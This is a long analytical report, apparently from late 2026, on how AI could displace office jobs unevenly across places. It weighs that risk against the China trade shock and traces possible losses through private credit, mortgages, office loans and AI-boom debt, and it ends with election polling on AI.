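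Digital Planet's *AI and the Emerging Geography of American Job Risk Methodology* calculates the exposure of Abilene, Texas, as an example. The town has 50 chief executives, each with an exposure of 0.63, so they contribute 31.5 to its total. All occupations together contribute 31,890.5. Dividing this by the town's 63,940 workers gives an exposure of 0.50.

This does not mean that AI will eliminate half of Abilene's jobs. The same score could describe a town where AI speeds up half of each person's work, or one where it speeds up all of the work for half the people and none for the others. Job losses are probably more likely in the second town, though an employer there might keep its staff and sell more, as the cotton mills did in the nineteenth century. The ratings also date from the time of GPT-4, so they may miss work that newer systems can do.

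### The case that losses would be spread out

The Economic Innovation Group compares exposure to AI with exposure to Chinese imports between 1991 and 2007. About 82% of American workers were in industries where Chinese imports did not grow as a share of output. Only about 5%, or 6 million people, were in industries where that share rose by 15 percentage points or more. The share rose by 70 points in toys and sporting goods and 77 in footwear.

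Exposure to Chinese imports was concentrated in a few places. The ten most exposed commuting zones had 5.8 times the exposure of the average zone, and the next 40 had 3.2 times. The ten zones most exposed to AI have only 1.2 times the average, because office work, unlike shoe manufacturing, is found in every town. Scattered losses are easier to absorb. According to the think tank, layoffs and business closures end roughly 30 million American jobs a year even outside recessions, and unemployment stays low because other employers are hiring.

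The Economic Innovation Group finds that workers exposed to AI are better educated and better paid than those who faced Chinese competition. Nobody knows how many of a job's tasks AI must be able to do before the job is at risk, so the group tried several cutoffs, and the finding held at each of them.

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | AI can do at least 50% of tasks | AI can do at least 90% of tasks |
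|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all workers | 5% | 27% | Less than 1% |
| Share in the top third of earners | About a third | 43% | Nearly two-thirds |
| Education | Most never went beyond high school | Most have at least a bachelor's degree | Three times as many have an advanced degree as stopped at high school or earlier |

During the China shock, low-wage workers in the exposed industries lost about 1.2 years' worth of their initial earnings over 16 years, compared with similar workers elsewhere. The best-paid third lost almost nothing, because they moved to other firms and industries before the mass layoffs.

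Switching industries may protect high earners less from AI than it did from Chinese imports. An accountant at a furniture maker hurt by imports could do the same job at a hospital. AI threatens occupations rather than industries, so an accountant replaced by software at one firm may find the same software at the next. High earners have savings and can retrain, but their pay during the China shock is weak evidence of how they would fare if demand for their skills fell everywhere.

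Many exposed workers are not high earners. *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top a ranking by French economists of occupations exposed to AI. Women hold 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed jobs in France, compared with 49.5% of all jobs.

The Economic Innovation Group acknowledges that AI could do more damage than the group expects. Job losses could come quickly, since replacing someone who works on a laptop might be as simple as installing an AI agent. They could also be widespread. If most of the exposed 27% lost their jobs, a huge part of the workforce would be unemployed and would cut its spending.

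The think tank considers this unlikely because AI on that scale would need many more data centres, which take time to build and face political opposition. It adds that a central bank can do more about a national slump than a local one, and that rapid growth would create demand for other workers. These are good reasons to expect a slower shock and a stronger response. But a shortage of computing power only delays displacement, and if a central bank cut rates because millions of office workers had lost their jobs, the crisis would already have begun.

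### The case for a wired belt

Digital Planet predicts job losses, not just exposure to AI. In its median scenario, AI displaces 9.3 million of 151 million American jobs, about 6%, within two to five years. The share is highest in the District of Columbia, at 11.3%. Among large metropolitan areas, it is highest in San Jose, the centre of Silicon Valley. The 25 most vulnerable cities include university towns such as Boulder, Ithaca and Ann Arbor.

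The researchers reach these figures in three main steps:

1. They estimate how much AI already automates each task, using records of what people do with Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. They assume that the most affected tasks are already 25% automated.
2. They assume that automation of every task follows the same S-shaped curve, and move all tasks the same distance along it. A task that is 1% automated today becomes 60% automated, and one that is 10% automated becomes 94% automated.
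3. They convert lost tasks into lost jobs using a statistical relationship between tasks, expertise and employment in recent decades, and then reduce the losses for physical work.

The second step largely determines the estimate of job losses. The researchers chose a distance of 5 units on the curve. They acknowledge that these units do not correspond to any fixed number of years, so the calculation gives no reason to expect the losses within two to five years. With a distance of 3 units, the task that is 1% automated today would reach only 17%. Digital Planet's scenarios range from 2.7 million to 19.5 million lost jobs.

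The index also leaves out jobs that AI creates, because its makers found too little evidence to estimate them, so it cannot predict whether a city's total employment will fall. Its ranking of places is probably more reliable than its totals, since moving faster or slower along the curve would affect programmers in every city.

### Why the maps disagree

The two organisations agree that AI exposure is highest in well-educated places, but they differ on how much higher it is there than elsewhere, partly because they measure different things.

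*The China shock hollowed out factory towns* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts, on the university's result. He said that 14 "knowledge-driven" metropolitan areas face 3.6 times the job loss and more than five times the income loss of traditional manufacturing. The table includes this and the other comparisons.

| What is measured | Places compared | Ratio | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
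| Exposure to Chinese imports | Ten most exposed commuting zones and the average zone | 5.8 | Economic Innovation Group |
| Exposure to AI | Ten most exposed commuting zones and the average zone | 1.2 | Economic Innovation Group |
| Predicted share of jobs lost to AI | District of Columbia and the whole country | 1.8 | Calculated from Digital Planet |
| Predicted job loss from AI | 14 knowledge areas and traditional manufacturing | 3.6 | Angelo |
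| Predicted income loss from AI | 14 knowledge areas and traditional manufacturing | More than 5 | Angelo |

Chakravorti's ratios are larger partly because they compare the most vulnerable places with some of the least vulnerable, not with the national average. If AI eliminated 10% of jobs in the knowledge cities, 6% nationally and 2.8% in factory towns, the knowledge cities would lose 3.6 times as large a share of their jobs as the factory towns, but only 1.7 times as large a share as the country.

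The ratio of 1.2 also partly reflects how researchers score exposure to AI. The score cannot exceed 100% of a job's tasks, so if the average place scored 50%, even a town where AI could speed up every task would score only twice the average. Exposure to imports has no such limit, and its average was low because most places had little of it.

Average task exposure can also hide differences in how many jobs are at risk. Two towns might both have an average exposure of 0.5, but in one, a tenth of the workers might be in occupations where AI can do nearly everything. If employers cut only those jobs, that town would lose far more jobs than the other. The gap in lost income is wider still because the most vulnerable workers in knowledge cities earn high salaries. Task counts show how widely AI could change work and job counts show how many people might need new employment, but lost income is the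 better guide to the threat to local shops and mortgages.

The total size of the shock matters as much as its concentration. The China shock cost the United States perhaps 1 to 2 million jobs, or roughly 1% of the total. If losses are proportional to exposure, the worst-hit places in the two cases compare as follows:

- China shock: 1% × 5.8 = 5.8% of jobs
- AI in Digital Planet's median scenario: 6.2% × 1.2 = 7.4% of jobs

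Even if the Economic Innovation Group is right that AI exposure varies little from place to place, a large enough AI shock could hurt the worst-hit places as much as Chinese imports did. But other places would lose nearly as much, so the jobs crisis would be more national than local. Displaced workers would have fewer places to move to, though the government would have a stronger reason to act.

Equally exposed towns can also lose different numbers of jobs, depending on which sites employers close. A bank might have ten support centres, each employing 2,000 people in a different town. If AI halved the staff it needed, the bank could keep all ten centres open half-empty, but closing five would save rent and managers' salaries. Five towns would then lose 2,000 jobs each, and the other five would lose none.

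Towns that lose the same number of jobs may recover at different rates. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* cites Manning and Aguirre (2026), who considered both which people and places are most exposed to AI job losses and which could adapt. Boulder may rank high for predicted losses and still recover quickly, because educated places have usually adapted well to past shocks. A small town that depends on one claims-processing centre could have average exposure but much worse prospects.

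### Two economists on the China comparison

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, expects AI to resemble the China shock and considers this good news. According to Rogelberg's *‘The gains will be substantial’* (2026), he argues that cheap Chinese parts made American manufacturers more productive, and that the sector's inflation-adjusted output rose by 50% between 2001 and 2024 while national unemployment mostly stayed low. He expects AI to create more jobs than it destroys, and cites radiology as one example, where AI has automated part of the work but the number of American radiologists has grown by about 10% in a decade.

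Slok may be right about the country as a whole, which would fit with AI-driven national growth, but local economies could still collapse. Factory towns suffered during the China shock while national output grew. An occupation exposed to AI can grow, as radiology has, but radiologists do much more than the tasks AI has taken over.

Gardels reports in *How The 'AI Job Shock' Will Differ From The 'China Trade Shock'* that David Autor, who helped name the China shock, thinks AI could also bring a big change quickly, but that its effects would be more geographically dispersed. Chinese imports hit particular manufacturing communities, whereas office work is everywhere. Autor notes that the United States has already lost millions of clerical jobs, and nobody talks about a "clerical shock" because there is "no clerical capital of America". But that loss took decades, and a sudden one might attract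 more attention even if it were just as scattered.

Autor also expects AI to change tasks within industries, whereas Chinese competition wiped out whole industries. Imports forced American firms to cut their prices, while AI will let many firms produce more cheaply. Like the firms that installed robots, these firms would still have profits to tax and could keep buying from local suppliers. Local property values may therefore hold up better than they did in the factory towns, but Autor still expects AI to displace workers.

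### Places built on one exposed trade

Autor's argument is weakest for an industry that sells little except work AI can do. Clerical work may not be concentrated in any one U.S. city, but the Philippines has an export industry that answers calls and processes paperwork for foreign companies. The industry's trade association, IBPAP, put its employment at about 1.8 million and its revenue at about $38 billion in 2024. Those figures equaled nearly 4% of the country's jobs and about 8% of its GDP.

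India's technology industry, which includes software services and outsourced office work, employed about 5.8 million people in the 2024–25 financial year, according to the trade association Nasscom. That is about 1% of the country's workers, but many of the industry's employees live in a few cities, such as Bengaluru and Hyderabad. The figures for both countries count jobs that AI could displace rather than jobs it has already displaced.

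If AI eliminated half of the outsourcing jobs in the Philippines, the direct loss would be about 900,000 jobs, or roughly 2% of national employment. A district where outsourcing supplied a quarter of all jobs would directly lose an eighth of its jobs if half of its outsourcing jobs disappeared, the same share as the imaginary commuting zone at the start of this report.

Compensation would also be harder than in the United States. When an American insurer replaces a call centre in Manila with AI, the insurer and the AI company keep the savings, and the Philippine government cannot easily tax either. For the winners to compensate the losers, as Kaldor argued they could, one country would have to pay another's workers. The Philippines would also earn less foreign currency, which could weaken the peso. A weaker peso would help the remaining exporters and families with relatives working abroad,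 but it would make imported food and fuel more expensive.

Low wages give these workers some protection. If handling an hour of calls costs $20 with an American employee, $6 with a Filipino one and $8 with AI, a company would automate its American call centre first. It might also move more of the remaining human work to Manila. This protection disappears once AI costs less than $6. Indian software companies could also sell clients help with installing AI, though that may require fewer people than writing the software did.

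Outsourcing hubs are therefore among the most likely places for a sector to collapse while growth continues elsewhere. It is less clear how much they matter for the fourth link. A crisis in Manila or Bengaluru could destabilize national politics in the Philippines or India, but most of the companies developing the most advanced AI are in the United States and China, so it would probably have little direct effect on the rules those companies face.

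### What has happened to jobs so far

By late 2026, AI had not caused widespread job losses in any of the countries researchers had studied closely, but young people were finding it harder to get hired. The most detailed evidence is from the United States, where Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records from ADP on 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

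Workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10% in the other three. The study's headline gap of 19% combines the two changes:

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) = 0.19

About half of the gap therefore comes from growth in the less exposed jobs. The loss is small compared with the whole workforce. People aged 22 to 25 made up less than 10% of the sample, and about 57% of them worked in the exposed occupations, so an 11% fall in that group is at most about 0.6% of all jobs in the sample (0.10 × 0.57 × 0.11).

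After 2022, employers hired fewer young workers into exposed occupations, but pay changed little. Young workers already in those occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, so layoffs do not explain the gap.

French data show a similar pattern. *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France post by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, found that permanent hiring of young people since late 2022 had fallen more in exposed occupations. Fewer contracts were also ending, and total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the decline at 75,000 permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. An Irish government report also found that employers had adjusted mainly by hiring fewer people, according to Gizmodo's *AI Is Starting to Show an Impact in Early Career Jobs*.

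The exception is Canada, where a Statistics Canada study found "no broad evidence" that AI had substantially reduced hiring or increased job separations, according to CityNews Toronto's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring* (2026). The hiring rate for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3% in jobs where AI could replace workers. If AI were the main reason for the decline, hiring should have fallen more in the second group. The hiring rate in coding jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had exceeded 5% around 2020 and 2021, so firms may have been correcting for overhiring during the pandemic.

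### How much of this is due to AI

The strongest reason to suspect that AI caused the declines in the American data is that they match how people use it. Employment of young workers fell most in occupations where people mainly use Claude to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mainly use it to improve their own work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found the gap outside technology firms and computer occupations, and it kept widening long after interest rates had peaked.

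Other results weaken the case. In the study's main comparison, young people's employment fell by about 18 percentage points in the most exposed fifth of occupations relative to the least exposed fifth. Controlling for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to about 9 points. The control may remove part of AI's effect, since AI is good at the kind of knowledge colleges teach, or graduates may have been struggling for other reasons. The exposed occupations had also boomed during the pandemic, and about 13 points of their later 30-point relative decline reversed that boom.

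The sample may also exaggerate the national effect. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in a large Census Bureau survey, too small to distinguish from zero. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

Remote work is another possible cause. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) reports a 28% fall in junior hiring in French office occupations and notes that jobs people can do from home are also easier to automate. A firm may hire fewer beginners because AI does their work or because they are hard to train remotely. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work explained much of the American pattern, whereas Brynjolfsson and colleagues, using different data, found that it explained little.

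*AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026) reports that companies cited AI for 121,401 announced job cuts in the first ten months of 2026, about 20% of the total counted by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. The number of jobs AI actually displaced could be lower or higher, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway and others may automate work without announcing it. Even if AI caused all of these cuts, they would equal only about 0.5% of the jobs normally lost to layoffs and closures in ten months.

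The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on employment, because the technology is too new and most firms still make only modest use of it. The evidence so far shows that AI had not caused mass unemployment by 2026, but it cannot show that AI has had no effect, since firms may have created jobs because of AI or cancelled hiring they never announced.

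### From fewer hires to lost jobs

A hiring freeze can shrink an occupation quickly without any layoffs. If 10% of its workers leave each year and employers replace none of them, the occupation loses 41% of its jobs in five years (1 − 0.9⁵). The loss falls on graduates who never get a first job, and aid for laid-off workers would not reach them. But young people can usually move or change plans more easily than a 55-year-old factory worker, and few of them have a mortgage to default on. So far, hiring freezes have been a different problem from the collapse of a town's main employer.

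Employers expect larger effects. Genre and Parpais report on a Banque de France survey of about 7,000 French firms in early 2026. The firms expected AI to moderately reduce employment over the next three years, but they did not expect to cut their selling prices significantly. This is worrying for workers because, in Bessen's account, automation increases employment only when lower prices attract enough new customers.

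Goldman Sachs economists also think that most of the displacement is still to come. In their outlook for 2027, which Cameron cites, they note that AI has not yet caused a wave of layoffs, and they expect a slightly weaker job market with little hiring or firing through 2027. They expect AI to displace more workers in the following years and warn that its full effect may appear only in a recession. In past recessions, employment in routine occupations dropped sharply and did not recover, especially when the recession followed a productivity boom.

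If they are right, steady employment during a boom is weak evidence that exposed places are safe. A recession could lead many employers to close offices at once, including offices they had kept open while business was good. Studies of AI and employment have so far mostly compared occupations, age groups and firms, so they would not show whether the closures were concentrated in a few towns.

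## Financial data: which lenders would lose if AI ruined an industry

When an employer replaces its office staff with AI, it cancels software subscriptions, lays off people with mortgages and stops renting a building that probably has a loan against it. In the 1920s, the resulting loan losses fell on small local banks. By 2026, investment funds made many of the riskiest business loans, while large banks, insurers and governments held or guaranteed much of the other debt. Bank failures did great political damage between the wars, and whether such failures could happen again depends on how losses would spread through the current mix of lenders.

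### Loans to software companies

Private credit is lending that investment funds make directly to companies, with money from pension schemes, insurers and wealthy individuals. Software firms were attractive borrowers because subscriptions brought in steady revenue at high margins. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, reports in *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption* (2026) that private credit loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to more than $500 billion at the end of 2025. By then they made up 19% of all direct loans.

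AI can reduce these companies' revenue if customers use it in place of the product, or if competitors use it to build a cheaper version. Many software firms also charge for each employee who uses the product, so they lose revenue when AI lets their clients cut staff. If a client pays $1,200 a year for each of 100 call-centre workers and then cuts the team to 40, the supplier's annual revenue from that client falls from $120,000 to $48,000, even if nobody has built a better product.

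A loan can look healthy for years after AI cuts the borrower's earnings. According to the Bank of England's July 2026 *Financial Stability Report*, a typical British company backed by private equity or private credit owes about six times its annual earnings. Suppose a software company earns $50 million a year before interest and owes $300 million at 10%, so it pays $30 million a year in interest. If AI cuts its earnings to $35 million, it can still pay the interest. But when the loan falls due, a new lender offering six times earnings would provide only $210 million, and the company would default unless its owners found the other $90 million.

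Citi (2026) similarly argued in April that a lender might refuse to extend a software company's loan even if the company's finances were not getting worse, because a lender renewing a loan for several years has to consider the borrower's long-term prospects. The bank estimated the private credit default rate at around 4.5% and expected it to reach 7%.

The most detailed data come from business development companies, American funds that must publish every loan they hold. *AI disruption in private credit* (Avalos, Cornelli and Eren, 2026) found that these funds had lent around $115 billion to software firms, about a fifth of all their lending. Less than 1% of the software loans were behind on payments, a smaller share than in the rest of the funds' portfolios. But late payments are a slow indicator of trouble, because some borrowers can add unpaid interest to their debt instead of missing a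 payment.

Software borrowers also paid about the same interest margins as other companies in late 2025. Avalos and colleagues suggest that the funds may have chosen sound borrowers, or that competition between lenders may have led them to charge too little for the risk. The rating agency KBRA (2026) leans towards the first explanation, calling the AI risk "diffuse and manageable" and expecting only a modest rise in defaults. But about three-quarters of the funds' software lending went to makers of products such as productivity and automation tools, which AI can replace most directly. Even if most borrowers adapt, as KBRA expects, lenders could lose heavily on the others.

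### How the losses could reach banks and insurers

Suppose a fund holds $100 of loans, having raised $50 from investors and borrowed $50 from a bank. A fifth of the loans are to software firms. If half of these default and the fund recovers half of what the defaulters owe, it loses:

100 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = $5

The investors lose a tenth of their money, and the bank can still get its $50 back. If a bank had made the same loans with $8 of its own capital, the loss would have used up more than half of it. Moving risky loans from banks to funds therefore makes bank failures less likely, as long as the funds have not borrowed too much.

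Banks' known links to private credit are moderate. In *What we know about private credit risks*, Oxford Economics puts banks' exposure to private credit at around $300 billion and insurers' at around $1 trillion, and considers major spillovers unlikely. Banks have a further $2 trillion of exposure to other non-bank financial firms, and this has been rising quickly. In *Private credit risks*, Capital Economics estimates that severe defaults might cost private credit lenders around 0.4% of US GDP, or roughly $130 billion. Losses of that size would be unlikely to cause a general banking crisis if many lenders shared them.

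It is less clear that the losses would be shared widely. About 60% of business development companies' software lending goes to firms that borrow from at least seven of these companies, so one default could cause losses at many of them at once. The five largest business development companies hold about 37% of the software loans.

Withdrawals could spread the damage. Non-traded funds hold about a quarter of the software loans and usually let investors withdraw a combined total of up to 5% of the fund each quarter. Chronograph's *Exploring AI’s Implications for Software Exposures in Direct Lending* (2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, withdrawal requests averaged 10.3% of shares at 10 of the 16 such funds that the rating agency Fitch follows. The cap stops a sudden run but gives investors a reason to request withdrawals early. A fund that pays out 5% every quarter shrinks by 19%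 in a year (1 − 0.95⁴). Research that Avalos and colleagues cite finds that cash and loan repayments are usually not enough to sustain these payouts. The fund then has to borrow, sell loans or stop lending, and healthy companies in other industries may lose their lender, as German firms did when Danatbank failed.

Insurers would probably feel the losses more slowly, since they have promised payments over decades and don't have to sell everything at once. But their involvement is growing. The Bank of England expects British life insurers to invest more in private markets, and notes that US private capital firms recently acquired two large ones. Most other private credit funds disclose less than the business development companies, so supervisors know less about who has lent to them.

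### Mortgages and consumer loans

Laid-off professionals usually have savings, so they might keep up their mortgage payments for several months before missing one. Debt deflation could follow if many of them then sold homes in the same city.

The US mortgage market is worth about $13 trillion, but only part of that belongs to people AI might displace. Suppose they owe 5% of it, or $650 billion. Chen's model gives heavily indebted borrowers a 40% chance of default within a year after a permanent 30% fall in income. If lenders recover 70% of each defaulted loan, the loss is:

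$650 billion × 0.40 × 0.30 = $78 billion

This loss is smaller than the one in Capital Economics' severe case for private credit. The estimate could be too high, because many professionals have modest debts, or too low, because some would lose much more than 30% of their income. A national mortgage crisis would probably require AI to displace a much larger group, or house prices to fall in places far from the cities where the layoffs began.

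Federal agencies and government-backed companies guarantee most American mortgages, so taxpayers would bear much of the cost of defaults. But the largest mortgages exceed the limit for these guarantees, and banks keep many of them. Defaults among highly paid people in expensive cities would hurt banks more than the same number of defaults among average earners. Credit card lenders would recover less of what they are owed than mortgage lenders would, because they have no house to sell.

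British households have less room for a loss of income than they did a few years ago. According to 信報財經新聞's *英國央行:AI借貸激增加劇金融體系風險* (2026), a Hong Kong news report on Bank of England figures, about 6.5 million households may face higher mortgage payments over the next three years, with a median increase of £100 a month. About a million households that refinanced before rates began rising in 2022 face a median increase of around £200 a month within a year. The Bank judges households resilient overall, and most people in work can manage these increases, but they would be much harder to pay after losing a professional salary.

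### Offices and city budgets

An office building that brings in $6 million a year after costs is worth $100 million to a buyer who wants a 6% return. Suppose the owner has borrowed $60 million against it. If the main tenant replaces staff with AI and gives up its space, halving the building's income, the same buyer would pay $50 million. The lender would lose $10 million if it seized the building and sold it at that price. If buyers became nervous and demanded an 8% return, the price would fall to $37.5 million and the lender would lose $22.5 million.

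This channel most resembles the farm crisis, because smaller American banks lend heavily against commercial property, often near their own branches. Its size depends on which offices employers close, so a national average is a poor guide to it. The Bank of England's scenario for testing private markets is a severe global recession in which British property companies lose 20% of their revenue and half of their share value. Damage could be worse in a city that lost its main office employer, since few other firms would want the empty space.

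City governments would lose money too. If a city gets 10% of its revenue from taxes on offices and their taxable value halves, it loses 5% of its revenue. It would also collect less sales tax and, in some cities, less wage tax. American cities generally have to balance their operating budgets, so they would have to cut services or raise taxes just as more residents needed help. A city's bondholders would lose money only if it defaulted, but residents would notice worse services much sooner.

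### The debt behind the AI boom

Lenders also face the opposite risk, that AI earns less than its investors expect. The Bank of England's November *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warns that AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making trouble in one part of the financial system more likely to spread.

Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's estimate that the largest cloud companies will issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the 2025 total and around 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion. The off-balance-sheet commitments include leases and guarantees that support separate companies set up to borrow for data centres.

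Circular deals can make the AI industry look healthier than it is. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in an AI company, which spends the money on the chip maker's products. The chip maker reports $10 billion of sales, but no outside customer has yet paid for anything. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a major customer. Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) reviewed 14 such deals for the International Monetary Fund in *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*. The deals involved about $300 billion of equity and $650 billion of debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue.

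Early defaults seem unlikely because most of the large cloud companies have little debt relative to their size and very high credit ratings. However, much of the debt runs for more than ten years. If a data centre becomes outdated in that time because it cannot support the latest chips, it may bring in too little to repay its lenders.

Politics has already affected the price of this investment. US shares rose the day after the November midterms, when it was clear that nobody would contest the result. The 4.4% fall in the S&P 500 came a day later, on 5 November, as investors considered what the result meant for AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Midterms Rattled AI Stocks* (2026) puts the technology-heavy Nasdaq's loss that day at 5.52%, and notes that candidates who campaigned against data-centre expansion had done well, as had the ballot measures. Shares partly recovered the next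 morning, but Nasdaq companies lost more than $4 trillion in value in the week before the Bank's report.

Borrowing can make such falls worse. A fund that promises three times the daily return on AI shares holds $300 of shares, or equivalent contracts, for every $100 its investors put in. If the shares fall by 5%, the fund loses $15 and has $85 left. To hold three times that amount, it must cut its holdings from $285 to $255 by selling $30 of shares into a falling market. The Council on Foreign Relations says such forced selling usually ends within days or weeks. A lasting fall would do more harm if investors cut their spending and companies responded by cutting jobs.

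In this episode, voters restricted data centres and investors lost money, the reverse of the usual order, in which bank failures anger voters. Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey gave a similar warning a few days later, according to EconoTimes' *BoE's Bailey says AI investment poses risks to financial stability* (2026), which lists weakening public trust among the threats to AI investment.

### How AI could ruin both groups of lenders

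A pension fund that owns both software loans and data-centre bonds could lose on both if AI does people's work well but earns its makers little. Competition could make AI so cheap that every insurer replaces its claims handlers, while the companies that borrowed to build data centres cannot charge enough to repay their debts. In other cases, one holding offsets the other. If AI succeeds and its makers profit, software companies default but AI companies repay. If AI disappoints, AI companies default but software companies repay.

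Voters could produce a similar result by blocking new data centres. The systems already running would keep displacing workers, but investors would lose the growth they had paid for. A bust could also cause a recession in which employers automate to save money. Goldman Sachs expects the full effect of AI on jobs to appear in such a recession.

Some of the same lenders also hold both kinds of debt. Private credit funds finance both data centres and software firms, and AI companies accounted for 41% of new US high-yield bonds in the first half of 2026, excluding refinancing. Investors who lost money on these bonds would probably be less willing to refinance a struggling software company. A bust could therefore cause a software firm that was declining gradually to default suddenly.

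### The 2028 scenario

*The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026) is a fictional memo from June 2028 that CitriniResearch published on its own website in February 2026. CitriniResearch credited the original question to Alap Shah, whom Invezz names as a co-author in *Citrini research* (2026). In the introduction, CitriniResearch calls the memo "a scenario, not a prediction" and presents it as preparation for an unlikely but severe outcome.

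The crisis develops in roughly five steps:

1. Companies replace office staff with AI and cancel the software licences those employees used. Sales growth collapses at the software company ServiceNow.
2. Zendesk, which sells customer-service software, defaults on a $5 billion private loan after AI agents make its product obsolete.
3. Investors lose confidence in other private loans, including those held by funds that had seemed safe because their investors could not quickly withdraw.
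4. Weak spending and further automation reinforce each other, as in Chen's model. Output keeps rising, but little of the income reaches consumers. The Online Citizen's *Citrini Research warns of 2028 economic collapse driven by artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the scenario's name for this as "Ghost GDP".
5. Unemployment reaches 10.2%, professionals struggle to pay their mortgages, and US shares have fallen 38% from their 2026 peak.

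Each step is possible, but together they require a very fast collapse. US unemployment would have to rise by 6.2 percentage points in the 19 months from November 2026, putting more than 10 million additional people out of work. Digital Planet's median scenario has AI displacing 9.3 million workers over two to five years, and some of those people would find other jobs. The Zendesk default would involve only about 1% of private credit's loans to software firms, so it would become a crisis only if investors concluded that many similar borrowers would fail.

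In *AI will upend operational models in a very short space of time*, the credit investor Duncan Sankey (2026) mocked the scenario by comparing it to a film script, but he agreed that the risk to the financial system was real, citing a fall of about a third in online travel companies' shares. Capital Economics' low estimate of private credit losses is a stronger objection, because it suggests that software defaults could not cause a general crisis without large losses elsewhere. Most of the scenario's damage therefore depends on job losses and mortgages, for which the evidence up to late 2026 was weakest.

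### Why local bank runs are less likely than in the 1920s

Deposit insurance now covers up to $250,000 per depositor at each American bank. This insurance, more varied borrowers, and access to Federal Reserve loans make local bank runs like those of the 1920s much less likely.

These protections work less well for a bank whose customers are rich and in the same industry. Silicon Valley Bank served mainly technology companies and their investors, most of its deposits exceeded the insured limit, and it had lost money on bonds when interest rates rose. In March 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and regulators closed the bank the next morning. The government then protected all its depositors. A similar bank in a city where many professionals had lost their jobs could face both a sudden run like this one and the slower withdrawals that weakened rural banks in the 1920s.

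Losses at funds, pension schemes and insurers would have different political effects from bank failures. When a town's bank failed, people there knew who had lost their money. Few employees know which fund lent to their company, and a pension scheme's losses fall on members in many places. This might make a local backlash less likely, but it could also make people readier to believe whatever explanation a politician offered.

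### What the stress tests cover

The Bank of England has studied two relevant crises, but their causes differ from that of the Citrini scenario. The test in its *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) starts with a disruption to world trade and energy supplies. The analysis in the July report starts when investors lower their expectations of AI profits.

| | Fall in AI shares | Private markets test | Citrini scenario |
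|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in US shares | 45% over six quarters | About 35% in the first year | 38% from the peak |
| Effect on output | UK GDP 2.2 points lower | UK GDP 4% lower | US output keeps rising |
| Highest unemployment | – | 7.5% (UK) | 10.2% (US) |
| Role of AI | Profits disappoint | Gains arrive slowly, but fear of AI hurts software firms | AI succeeds and displaces office workers |

The Bank concluded that British banks could withstand the fall in AI shares because they had already passed tests of worse recessions. This is reassuring, since the fall was even larger than Citrini's, but the analysis leaves out AI's wider effects on the economy, including on jobs.

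The private markets test covers more of the lenders at risk. In its scenario, technology companies lose 20% of their revenue, some funds limit withdrawals, and a large life insurer gets into trouble. The Bank has asked 46 banks, funds, insurers and other investors how they would respond, and plans to show them the combined results and let them change their answers. This could reveal, for example, that several funds expect to sell loans to the same buyers. The Bank of England's *Private markets system-wide exploratory scenario* (2026) states that the test will not show whether any particular firm would survive. The test focuses on lending to British companies and excludes loans for commercial property. The final report is not due until 2027.

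Neither exercise tests what would happen if AI worked well and permanently reduced professional incomes in a few cities while national output grew. Such a test would need to combine data on mortgages, office loans and bank deposits in the same places, because a lender could survive problems with any one of them but fail if all three had problems at once. The Bank of England plans further work on AI's effects through the labour market.

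## Surveys and elections: political reactions to AI up to late 2026

American opinion turned against AI before it had ruined an industry or a bank. Fortune (2026) cited an NBC News poll in which AI was less popular than President Trump or the federal immigration agency that carries out deportations. *AI is primarily a blue state problem* (Bove, 2026) reports a University of Pennsylvania survey from May 2026 in which 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government was doing too little to regulate AI. Only 20% of voters thought Republicans would handle AI best, and 19% chose Democrats.

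Yet hardly anyone called AI the country's main problem. When Fox News asked Americans in April to name the most important issue in their own words, at most 1% mentioned AI. After the November midterms, the Republican polling firm Cygnal found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes, also at 1% (reported in Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But another poll found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress (cited in Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #85*).

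These figures are compatible if Cygnal made voters choose one issue and the other pollster let them rate each issue separately. A voter might call prices, corruption, the Iran war and AI all major factors, but name prices when allowed only one answer. The 1% better indicates how many votes AI decided by itself. The 56% suggests that many people would listen to a candidate who talked about AI, although more voters in that poll cited the cost of living and government corruption.

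### What workers expect from AI

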